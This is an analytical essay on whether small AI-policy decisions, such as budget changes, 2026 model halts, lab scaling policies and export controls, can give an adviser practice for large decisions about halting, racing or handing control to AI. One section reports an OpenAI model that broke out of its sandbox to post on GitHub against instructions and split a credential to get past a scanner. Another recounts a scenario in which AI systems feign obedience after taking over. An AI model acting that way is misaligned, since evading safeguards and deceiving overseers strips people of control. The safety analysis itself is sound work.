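Suppose the case for regulating a technology grows by one unit a year. A government that responds every year makes ten changes of one unit in a decade. A government that waits until the backlog reaches ten units makes a single change of ten in the tenth year. Both end up with the same policy, but an adviser to the second government has had no smaller changes to practise on.

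If this explanation is right, policy should jump more where agreement is harder to reach. Political scientists compared 15 sets of US data, including budgets, election results and stock market returns, and found that institutions where collective action was harder had longer quiet periods and more extreme changes. A company whose chief executive can decide alone might therefore respond to AI in smaller steps than a legislature, though a chief executive's attention is limited too.

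### What the budget studies found

Budgets suit this research because governments record them in money, every year, under similar headings. If yearly changes were the sum of many small, independent influences, they would roughly follow a bell curve, with many moderate changes and almost no extreme ones. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared changes in national and local budgets in North America and Western Europe. It found far more tiny and very large changes than a bell curve would produce, and fewer moderate ones.

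The researchers described the large changes with a power law, in which the share of changes bigger than some size s is proportional to s^(−a). Doubling s halves that share if a is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2, so extreme changes are more common when a is smaller. The researchers found that large increases and large cuts both followed power laws, but with different exponents. They also found that local budgets jumped less than national ones.

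The pattern doesn't seem to depend on one country's constitution. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010) found similar mixtures of small, medium and large budget changes over several decades in Denmark and the United States, whose political systems are very different. Within the national totals, however, the mixture differed greatly between kinds of spending, while similar kinds had similar mixtures in both countries. An exponent for a whole budget may therefore be a poor description of any one area of policy, including AI.

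In *The shape of the budget*, Cavalieri (2025) studies European public spending and describes the usual pattern as very small changes, with rare extreme shifts that crises set off. In *The other side of chaos*, Workman and Thomas (2025) examine 21,918 changes in local budgets in West Virginia over a decade that included the COVID-19 pandemic. They argue that a sudden large increase, like a cut, can be difficult for local leaders because it adds to their uncertainty.

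### Is it really a power law?

Many distributions have more extreme values than a bell curve, and they are hard to tell apart. Researchers often plotted the size of budget changes against their frequency on logarithmic scales and took a straight line as evidence of a power law. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, 2019) points out that other distributions can also look straight on such a plot. Fatke retested 204 yearly changes in US federal spending with a stricter method.

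He fitted a power law to the largest changes, simulated many datasets from it, and calculated what share of them fitted the law worse than the real data did. A share of 10% or less would have ruled the law out. The shares were 25% for total spending, 42% for defence and 62% for domestic spending, so a power law remained possible. But none of the three other distributions he tried fitted significantly better or worse. He had only 48 to 69 changes in each tail, even with two centuries of budgets. He also mixed a histogram of the real data with histograms of simulated data, and found it hard to pick out the real one.

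Percentages can exaggerate the jumps. A programme that grows from $1 million to $3 million has tripled, but the extra $2 million is small for a government. *Referee report for “Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective”* simulates budgets with 19 categories over 50 periods. Under reasonable conditions, even independent draws from a bell curve produced percentage changes with unusually many extreme values. The theory also usually assumes that the problems governments face vary in size along a bell curve. If the problems themselves come in bursts, governments may make large changes without having delayed.

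Prange and Serritzlew, in *Interdependence, Complexity, and Policy Punctuations*, accept that budget changes have heavy tails but say that nobody knows why this is true everywhere. They suggest that four simple features of any budget may be the cause. If so, the pattern might not extend to other decisions, such as whether to halt a training run. The comparison of 15 US data sets partly supports this doubt, because only the budgets had power-law tails. A distribution with much rarer extremes fitted the other data sets best.

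In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach criticise kurtosis, a common measure that rises when a distribution has a tall peak and heavy tails. They would replace it with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, to show how concentrated the total change is in a few large changes. Someone building a scale of stakes also needs to know the gap between the largest decision and the next largest, which neither measure gives.

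### The gap below the largest decision

If the stakes of decisions are independent and follow a power law, the share of decisions with stakes above s is proportional to s^(−a). The chance that the largest decision has more than r times the stakes of the second-largest is then r^(−a). This is because, among decisions with stakes above s, the share with stakes above r times s is r^(−a), whatever s is. When s is the stakes of the second-largest decision, exactly one decision has higher stakes, and nothing else is known about them, so the same probability applies.

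The number of decisions doesn't affect how many times larger the biggest one is likely to be than the second biggest. If a company makes ten times as many decisions, most of the added ones will be small. Its two biggest decisions will probably both be larger, but the ratio between them is as likely to be extreme as before.

The ratios between neighbouring decisions tend to be smaller further down the ranking. The second-largest decision is more than r times the third only if both of the top two exceed r times the third. Each does so with probability r^(−a), so both do with probability r^(−2a). Decisions of similar size are therefore easiest to find among the smallest ones, where an adviser's mistakes matter least.

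An adviser also needs the smaller decision to come first. If decisions of all sizes arrive in random order, the second largest is as likely to come after the largest as before it. For a long series, the chance that the largest decision is more than r times every earlier one is:

ln(r^a) / (r^a − 1)

This is higher than r^(−a), partly because the largest decision sometimes comes early, before the adviser has much of a record. The table gives the chances of a tenfold gap.

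| Exponent a | Largest is over 10 times the second largest | Second largest is over 10 times the third | Largest is over 10 times every earlier decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 53% |

A tenfold gap is one step on the earlier ladder from a million dollars to a trillion. Missing one step would weaken an honest adviser's record only moderately, but the same gap could give a disloyal adviser a reason to behave well through dozens of smaller decisions. Wider gaps are rarer. When a is 1, the largest decision has about a 5% chance of being more than 100 times as large as every earlier one.

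These values of a are illustrations, because nobody has measured the exponent for the stakes of AI decisions. Fatke's estimates for US spending, which run from 4.8 to 7.8, can't be used instead, because he rescaled the data so that the smallest change counted as 1, and this alters the ratios the formula depends on. In his units the largest change in total spending is 2.85 and the median is 1.06, so the largest is less than three times the median, whereas it is about thirty times the median when both are measured from zero.

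The result also depends on assuming a power law. In a log-normal distribution, one of the alternatives that fitted Fatke's data equally well, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. If about two-thirds of decisions are within a factor of seven of the median, the largest of 100 decisions has about a 3% chance of being more than ten times the second largest. Among 10,000 decisions, the chance is below 1%. In an exponential distribution, which Fatke also could not reject, the largest of 100 decisions has only about a 2% chance of being even twice the second largest. The budget data are therefore compatible with either a large gap between the two largest decisions or almost none.

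### Stakes, dependence and rehearsal

A change in spending is a poor measure of stakes. A parliament that doubles a research budget can cut it the next year, while a rule that lets AI systems approve their own successors might cost nothing and be impossible to reverse. The calculation also covers only the size of the possible loss, not reversibility or the kind of problem.

Stakes also have an upper limit, since nobody can lose more than everything, whereas a power law allows ever larger values. If an earlier decision already put a tenth of everything at risk, a later one can have stakes at most ten times as high. This limits how much decisions can differ in size, but not in how reversible they are.

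Real decisions are also not independent. A single crisis can force a government to make several large decisions in the same week. They may be close in size, but the government makes the last before it knows how the first turned out. By contrast, if stakes rose steadily, larger decisions would tend to come later, so the second largest would more often come before the largest and give an adviser some practice.

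The strongest reason to doubt that large budget changes happen without a build-up comes from one of the theory's founders. In *How budgets change*, Segal and Baumgartner (2024) object that nearly all the budget tests pool yearly changes and so discard their order. Using the same data as the classic studies, they look for runs of years in which spending moves in one direction, ignoring a one-year reversal if the next year offsets it. This method can detect large changes that aren't visible in any single year. A budget that grows by 10% a year for twenty years ends up almost seven times as large, but a yearly test would count twenty modest changes.

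Early research on punctuated equilibrium followed individual policies over time, as Segal and Baumgartner note, but the later budget studies ignored the order of changes. That order matters a good deal to an adviser, because twenty successive rises of 10% offer nineteen chances to learn from the previous rise, while a single sevenfold rise offers none.

A sudden policy change can also follow long preparation. *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making* lists several routes to a major change, including crises, public outrage, and a breakthrough after many years of experience with a policy. Officials who have run a small programme for a decade may know a great deal about how a large one would work. The same article says that a bold reform often gives way to small steps once officials have to carry it out. A government could then stop or correct the reform before the stakes reach their full size,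 if the legislation allows it.

### No measurements for AI policy

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how the sizes of AI policy changes are distributed. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) applies the idea to technical performance rather than policy. It points out that researchers must specify what they are measuring and over what period, and the same would apply to policy. For example, ten small amendments in a year look like gradual change when counted by the month but like one large change when counted by the year.

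Existing work on AI policy mostly counts events or examines language. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* uses a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, and finds that they rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. This looks like a punctuation in how often governments acted, but the count doesn't measure how much each action changed. *How the European Parliament discussed AI* (2026), published by the German internet research centre CAIS, describes a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer which found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed remarkably stable from 2020 to 2024. Even ChatGPT had little effect on them, though the Parliament adopted a major AI law during that period.

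Counting each US bill as one decision would also be misleading, because a bill that creates a study group would get as much weight as a ban. Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes Dean Ball, a technology official in the Trump administration, as saying that only a few dozen of more than 1,000 bills were substantive regulation. Legislators also often borrow and refine language from other proposals, according to an analysis of 1,804 state and federal bills by ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties organisation and a research centre at Brown University. Twenty states that adopt nearly the same text therefore do not give an adviser twenty independent tests.

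State laws that borrow text from other states can still be useful trials for later legislation. *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's dissertation on state bills from 2017 to 2025, describes the states as early experimenters in the absence of comprehensive federal regulation. If one state's law fails, others can change the text before they adopt it, and Congress can learn from all of them. If Congress then passes a law, a list of federal decisions alone would show one large step and omit the smaller state laws that came before it.

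## Decisions to halt or to race and their smaller predecessors

By the end of August 2026, OpenAI had suspended one of its models and paused its largest training run. The US government had also forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model. These are small versions of one critical decision, whether to halt AI development. Small versions of the other critical decision, whether to race a rival, are older and more scattered.

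### An internal pause at OpenAI

The smallest of these halts took place inside OpenAI. The company had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff began using the model, it kept trying after it reached the limits of its sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a model away from outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces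 and rejoined them where the scanner would not detect it.

OpenAI's existing tests had caught none of this, and the company suspended access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that can stop a session and that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step may look harmless by itself. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if the command had not timed out.

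OpenAI's halt was an unusually good opportunity to test an adviser, because little was at stake, OpenAI could restore access at any time, and it knew within weeks whether the repairs worked. The replay also showed roughly what would have happened without the new safeguards, which people who halt something rarely find out. An adviser could have predicted which failures would recur, and staff could have checked the predictions.

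OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub posting, but other researchers had already copied the model's method, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. The method was only a faster way to train a small language model, but if it had been a way to attack a power grid, the copies would have mattered far more than the pause.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*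 (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the order on June 30, and both models were back on July 1, though Mythos only for approved organisations. In a letter that DW describes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to, such as reporting malicious activity,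 and kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

A government adviser could have quickly checked whether the Amazon report showed that Fable could do something other models could not. Anthropic's tests indicate that it did not, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It is harder to judge whether the withdrawal was a good decision. If the report showed nothing special, the government took a product from a very large number of users for little reason. But it obtained a better safeguard and several promises, and nobody can count the attacks the withdrawal might have prevented in those nineteen days.

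### A limit before launch

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices made a milder request, asking OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. Everyone else got the model on July 9, after more government testing, as Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported.

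OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with the order that left Anthropic no choice. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to such limits becoming permanent, because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had also found that the model could locate weaknesses in the code of Chrome and Firefox but could not turn them into a complete attack on its own.

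The two cases suggest that officials can adjust the size of a halt. They went from recalling a model to limiting its launch, and then widened access in stages, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. But the recall, the harsher measure, came first, so an adviser that needed practice on a limited launch before advising on a recall would not have had it in June.

The limit on GPT-5.6 also produced almost no evidence about whether imposing it was wise. No disaster followed the wider release, but that may be because the model was safe all along.

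### A training run on hold

The closest match to the board's question about stopping a training run came in August. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, a coming model called Astra performed so well in early tests that OpenAI could not "rule out Critical capability level", according to a company statement quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Critical is the higher of two danger thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. A model at the lower threshold, High, needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at Critical needs them during development.

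OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer while it trained at a smaller scale and checked how the models behaved. It also isolated its research computers more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. The company later reported that it restarted the large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some smaller ones.

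Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. For an adviser, this is a real intermediate case between smaller decisions and a decision to halt or race, because OpenAI had to judge how a stronger model would behave before it existed, and weigh the losses from delay against a danger nobody had yet seen. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. It could end the pause whenever the delay became too harmful to its interests, so the pause tested its judgement about safeguards much more than its willingness to stay stopped.

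### What a few weeks show about several years

The table compares the four cases with a halt that lasts for years and binds rival companies and states. The entries are judgements, as in the earlier table.

| Halt | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Kind of problem | How clearly the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI suspends an internal model | Small | Yes, except for what the model had already published | Finding and repairing faults in the company's own model | Quite clearly, through replayed incidents |
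| The government forces out Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Moderate | Yes, after 19 days | A government judging one company's safeguards | In part, through tests on other models |
| The government limits GPT-5.6 | Moderate | The limit, yes; the later release, only in part | Agreeing terms before a launch | Hardly at all |
| OpenAI holds its largest run | Larger, since its next models depend on it | Yes, apart from the lost time | Judging whether to train a stronger model | In part, through smaller runs |
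| Rivals halt together for years | Possibly everything, if they halt too late or one of them cheats | Perhaps not | Verifying and enforcing a promise among opponents | Over years, or never |

The first four rows appear to rise in steps. Each halt stopped something somewhat different, and officials and staff could observe at least part of what followed. An adviser that had seen all four would know how quickly a company can shut off a model, which repairs allow it to return, and how a delay affects research. Advice on a long halt would draw on all of this.

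The nineteen-day withdrawal did not test the hardest part of a long halt, which is getting rivals to keep to it. The order covered access to two models of one company, inside the country that issued it. It did not require Anthropic to stop training their successors, and OpenAI launched a competing model, though only to 20 companies, before the order ended. The government did not have to inspect a foreign data centre or persuade anyone that rivals had stopped too.

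The length of a halt also matters, because cheating on a longer halt brings a larger reward. Suppose capability doubles every four months for a company that keeps working. A company that secretly works through a nineteen-day halt ends up about 11% ahead of those that stopped. After a year it is eight times as capable as they are, and after two years 64 times. A rival may keep a short promise because it would gain so little by breaking it. In that case, its compliance for nineteen days would be poor evidence that it would comply for two years, just as an adviser's good advice on small decisions is poor evidence of loyalty on large ones.

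A three- or six-month halt by two or more companies would fill some of the gap. It would be long enough to make cheating worthwhile and short enough for a deceived company to have some chance of catching up. None of the 2026 cases came close to that.

### Written promises to pause

Companies had tried to settle the larger halts in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels. Each level listed the safeguards needed for models above a certain capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. On paper, the company would have to stop at any level where it could not show that it was ready.

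In May 2025 Anthropic moved up one level in its safety policy by activating the level 3 safeguards, mainly to prevent people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the company could do this alone and at reasonable cost. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them as its models got closer to them. In February 2026, as its models approached those levels, it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

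The company gave several reasons. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher levels, since a RAND report it cites describes the strongest standard of protection against theft by states as "currently not possible". It had also proved hard to tell which level a model had reached. The company's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available before such studies could finish, so the time needed to learn the lesson, as used in the earlier calculation, had become longer than the time between models.

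Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that it had an escape clause from the start, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. On balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept, but they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also doubt that a published report admitting to such risks would alarm people as much as a pause.

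The commitments that replaced the pledge depend on what rivals do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither commitment covers a company with careless rivals close behind, which is roughly the position of the board deciding on its training run. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

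OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to confirm this first and to announce any change. It is also rewriting its framework, including the upper levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company began the rewrite in August because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, most of which it had imagined in 2023.

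Someone who expects a jump can cite this history as strong evidence. At the lower levels, decisions depended on whether a company could build a filter or secure its computers, and an adviser could build up a record on such questions. Decisions at the higher levels came to depend on what competitors would do, and the company stopped committing to them in advance. The gradual view still has some support, because OpenAI's Critical threshold led to a pause and the revised policies name the conditions for the next one. An adviser could start building a record now by predicting, every few months, whether competitors will meet those conditions.

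### Halts that nobody has carried out

The largest proposals have no working predecessor. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no set end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports doing so.

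In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would cover less, but it would hardly be low-stakes practice for the full ban if it applied to the systems that people most fear losing control of.

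An adviser on an AI moratorium could learn something about how such promises begin and fail from an earlier pause in nuclear testing. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all refrained from testing nuclear weapons, without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. Two years later the same three governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. But compliance with an AI moratorium would probably be harder to check, because a training run looks from outside much like any other use of a data centre, whereas other countries could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away.

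A ban in one country would also leave the international problem unsolved. If Congress passed the Sanders and Casar bill, American companies would have to stop, but their foreign competitors would not. The ban would be a larger version of the order to Anthropic, and its effect would depend mostly on people it does not bind.

### Small decisions to race

A company races when it moves faster or accepts more risk because of what a competitor might do. Most such choices are about when to release a model. In August 2026, Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, and days later OpenAI paused some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that these choices could put the two companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public.

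An adviser gets plenty of practice on release dates, but the possible loss does not rise evenly with the length of a delay. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. It can delay by a week, a month or two months and lose only some revenue, but a four-month delay would lose it the lead. An adviser with a perfect record on the three shorter delays has never had to judge what happens after the rival gets ahead. Anthropic's revised policy has the same threshold, because its promise to delay applies only while the company is in the lead.

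A direct agreement between companies would avoid that problem, and companies have expressed interest in one for years. In an early statement of its plans, OpenAI wrote that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important. It also cited a clause in its charter about helping other organisations with safety in the late stages of development instead of racing them. That clause covers only the highest-stakes decisions. A first agreement could be much smaller. For example, two companies could each agree to wait a month for the results of a shared safety test.

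American antitrust law may block even that. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts consulted in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

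Whatever a court decides, the suit makes small steps riskier. Two companies that want to start with a one-month delay must worry about a claim from subscribers, while governments can negotiate a treaty, a far larger decision, without that worry. If lawyers advise the companies not to talk, the law will have removed an intermediate step that technology and competition had left possible.

Governments have had more practice with such decisions, through export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then produced versions that fell just under the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover them. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of another such chip, the H20, and about three months later agreed to allow them again. China has its own controls. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies,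 with an exemption for technology that is already public, AsiaOne reported.

This is the best example so far of a series of small racing decisions. Each move brought a visible response within a year, and an adviser could have predicted it. Most of the moves were reversible. Their overall effect is much harder to judge, because a restriction that slows a rival this year may push it to build its own chip industry, which it would keep if the restriction ended.

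### Sabotage and deterrence between states

Measures that states take against each other's AI projects carry higher stakes than export controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that if one state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would treat this as a threat to their survival and disable the project before it succeeded. Every state would know this, so none could safely make the attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

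A rival can escalate in steps. It might begin by spying on the project, then sabotage it covertly, for instance by having an insider tamper with a training run. Next it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with malicious software. It could then physically attack data centres, and finally make threats that reach beyond AI. The three recommend that states make these steps clear to each other in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would not kill many people.

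These actions form a graded series in how much damage they could do and how hard it is to reverse. Spying leaves the project intact, tampering may delay it by weeks, and a destroyed data centre takes far longer to replace. The kind of problem also stays fairly constant, since an adviser must predict at each step how an opponent will react. However, the results are hard to observe, partly because covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for an ordinary fault. If the victim then does nothing, the attacker cannot tell whether the victim was deterred or did not notice. If deterrence succeeds at the upper steps, those attacks never happen and leave no record.

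States have some experience from other fields. Around 2010, the Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. This covert sabotage of a strategic technology did not start a war. It is unclear whether a nuclear-armed state would show the same patience about an AI project that it believed would decide the century.

### How a rival's reaction changes the large case

A numerical example shows why a rival's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it will do next. Suppose a state estimates that attacking an opponent's project would bring it 100 units of harm, and it will attack only if letting the project continue would be worse. The opponent makes three advances, which harm the state by 1, 5 and 20 units. The state protests but does not attack. An adviser that predicted restraint each time has been right all three times. The fourth advance would do 150 units of harm,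 and the state attacks. The state used the same rule throughout, but its past behaviour did not directly show where its limit was.

The jump view is strongest for decisions to halt or to race. When a decision is mainly about nature or engineering, a larger version is often a harder version of the same problem. In a race, the opponent also sees the stakes and responds to them. A competitor that tolerates a faster release may behave quite differently if it expects to lose for good, and no smaller advance can create that expectation. GPT-5.2's opponents in Payne's wargames faced the same problem near the deadline, and a race that one side can win permanently has a last turn too.

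People who hold the gradual view can answer that real opponents seldom go from silence to attack. They complain, impose sanctions, recall diplomats and move troops, and each action reveals something about what they will not accept. In the example, the state's protests might have grown louder between the first advance and the third. An adviser could have estimated the limit of 100 by understanding why the state protested, but not by only counting quiet outcomes. So a record of racing decisions is more useful if the examiner scores the adviser's forecasts of how strongly a rival will react, and why, as well as how well the advice turned out.

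That answer works best when the rival wants its limits known, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to announce theirs. A rival that hopes to strike by surprise, or that does not know its own limit until it reaches it, reveals much less. The export controls are encouraging because the responses to them were mostly open, but they involved nothing that either side saw as final.

### Rules built in grades

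If the middle steps do not arise on their own, rules could create them. Several company policies and state laws already set thresholds, though the consequences of crossing them differ considerably. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and imposes further duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a federal scheme in which an agency could choose among remedies of increasing severity.

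| Rule | Steps | What follows at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy until February 2026 | Levels 2 and 3, with higher ones largely undefined | Put the safeguards in place, or pause |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High, then Critical | Safeguards before release, then also during development |
| California's SB 53 | Size of the training run, then revenue | Report on models and serious incidents, then also publish a safety framework |
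| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's proposal for a federal law | Remedies for inadequately tested or unsafe models | Fines, then a bar on releasing further models, then in extreme cases limits on those already in use |

The state laws mostly determine who must report. A developer that trains with a hundred times the Californian threshold has the same kind of duties as one that has just passed it, and neither law requires a company to stop at a given level of danger. The laws therefore add few intermediate decisions about halting. They can still help an adviser's examiner, because published frameworks and incident reports are evidence of how earlier decisions turned out. A company that must report a serious incident within 72 hours is also less likely to forget that its adviser had called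 the model safe.

OpenAI's two thresholds come closer to creating new decisions, since a company can fail the test for release and still pass the one for continued development. Astra shows that this can matter in practice, because a policy with only a release threshold would not have applied to a model still in training.

But a threshold only creates a useful decision if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic could not tell for biological risk, and OpenAI stopped work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, though it had not shown that the model had reached it. The company then has to decide how much doubt it will tolerate. An adviser can practise on that question, since better tests may later show whether the model had crossed the threshold. This practice doesn't work if the company avoids finding out, which the old pause commitment gave Anthropic some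 reason to do.

The remedies in Anthropic's proposal would produce the clearest series of increasingly severe decisions. An agency might fine a developer for a weak evaluation, later bar it from releasing another model until it fixed the fault, and only in an extreme case restrict a model that people already use. One option would require the agency to go to court for each remedy, so a judge would examine its reasons. A judge's review is an imperfect test of whether the agency was right, but it is much better than the silence that followed the limit on GPT-5.6. Anthropic has said since the June order that it wants the government to block unsafe models through a process like this.

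Even the most severe of these remedies would restrict a single developer under one country's law. The government had already done that on June 12, without the process. A halt that binds a foreign rival would still need someone to check what that rival was training, and an adviser would get no practice at that from any of the rules in the table.

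## Handing over control in many steps or in one

A company can hand control to AI systems one task at a time. It might let a model write code this year, run experiments next year, and choose the experiments the year after. An adviser could build a record at each step, so handing over control looks easier to practise than a long halt or a race. But people may not notice which step made the handover irreversible, and then nobody will check whether the adviser was right about that step.

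### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, distinguishes trust handoffs from decision handoffs in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft he posted in March 2026. People make a trust handoff when they rely on AI systems not to do irreparable harm, and a decision handoff when they let the systems make the decisions in practice. Either can happen without the other. He gives a small and a large example of each. The large ones come from AI 2027, a fictional scenario his group published in 2025 about a company called OpenBrain.

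| Kind of handoff | Small example | Large example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Claude writes most of the code for Kokotajlo's project. It could hide security flaws he would not notice, but he thinks it probably won't | September 2027: thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 help run their own network security, advise OpenBrain's leaders, and design and align their successor |
| Decision | He gives Claude a goal and accepts what it suggests, unless he can see within two seconds that it is absurd | July 2028: a system called Safer-4 negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee approves, because Safer-4 has talked it out of every earlier objection |

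Kokotajlo says that both kinds are matters of degree. People may be trusting a single copy of a model that guards a network, or many models from rival companies that monitor one another and could take over only by colluding. Taking over may be easy for the models or barely possible. AI systems that make decisions may be free to do anything, or may need approval from people who veto whatever looks bad. He also gives an example of intermediate size, a hospital that lets an AI system manage much of its patients' care because the system is more competent than the staff. The hospital is then also trusting the system not to kill the patients.

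He expects the large trust handoff to come first, possibly long before the other. In the ending of AI 2027 where AI systems take over, the point of no return is around September 2027, but the systems pretend to be obedient for at least several months afterwards. Executives and politicians continue to argue and give orders, which the systems carry out. A company that was scoring its adviser would see the adviser's record improve during those months, although the company could no longer do anything about a bad result.

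Kokotajlo also predicts that the people in charge of AI will trust it too early and hand over decisions to it too late. If so, a person may still be approving every recommendation long after the AI systems could take control. Those approvals would add to the adviser's record and look like a safeguard without protecting anyone.

### Whether anyone would notice the moment

A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft doubts that anyone will make a decision that feels like handing over trust. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and the board spends little time watching them. But nobody would say the board had handed over trust, because the employees have strong reasons not to destroy the company. The commenter would rather ask how closely people oversee AI systems, how good the checks and balances are, and how much depends on a single system.

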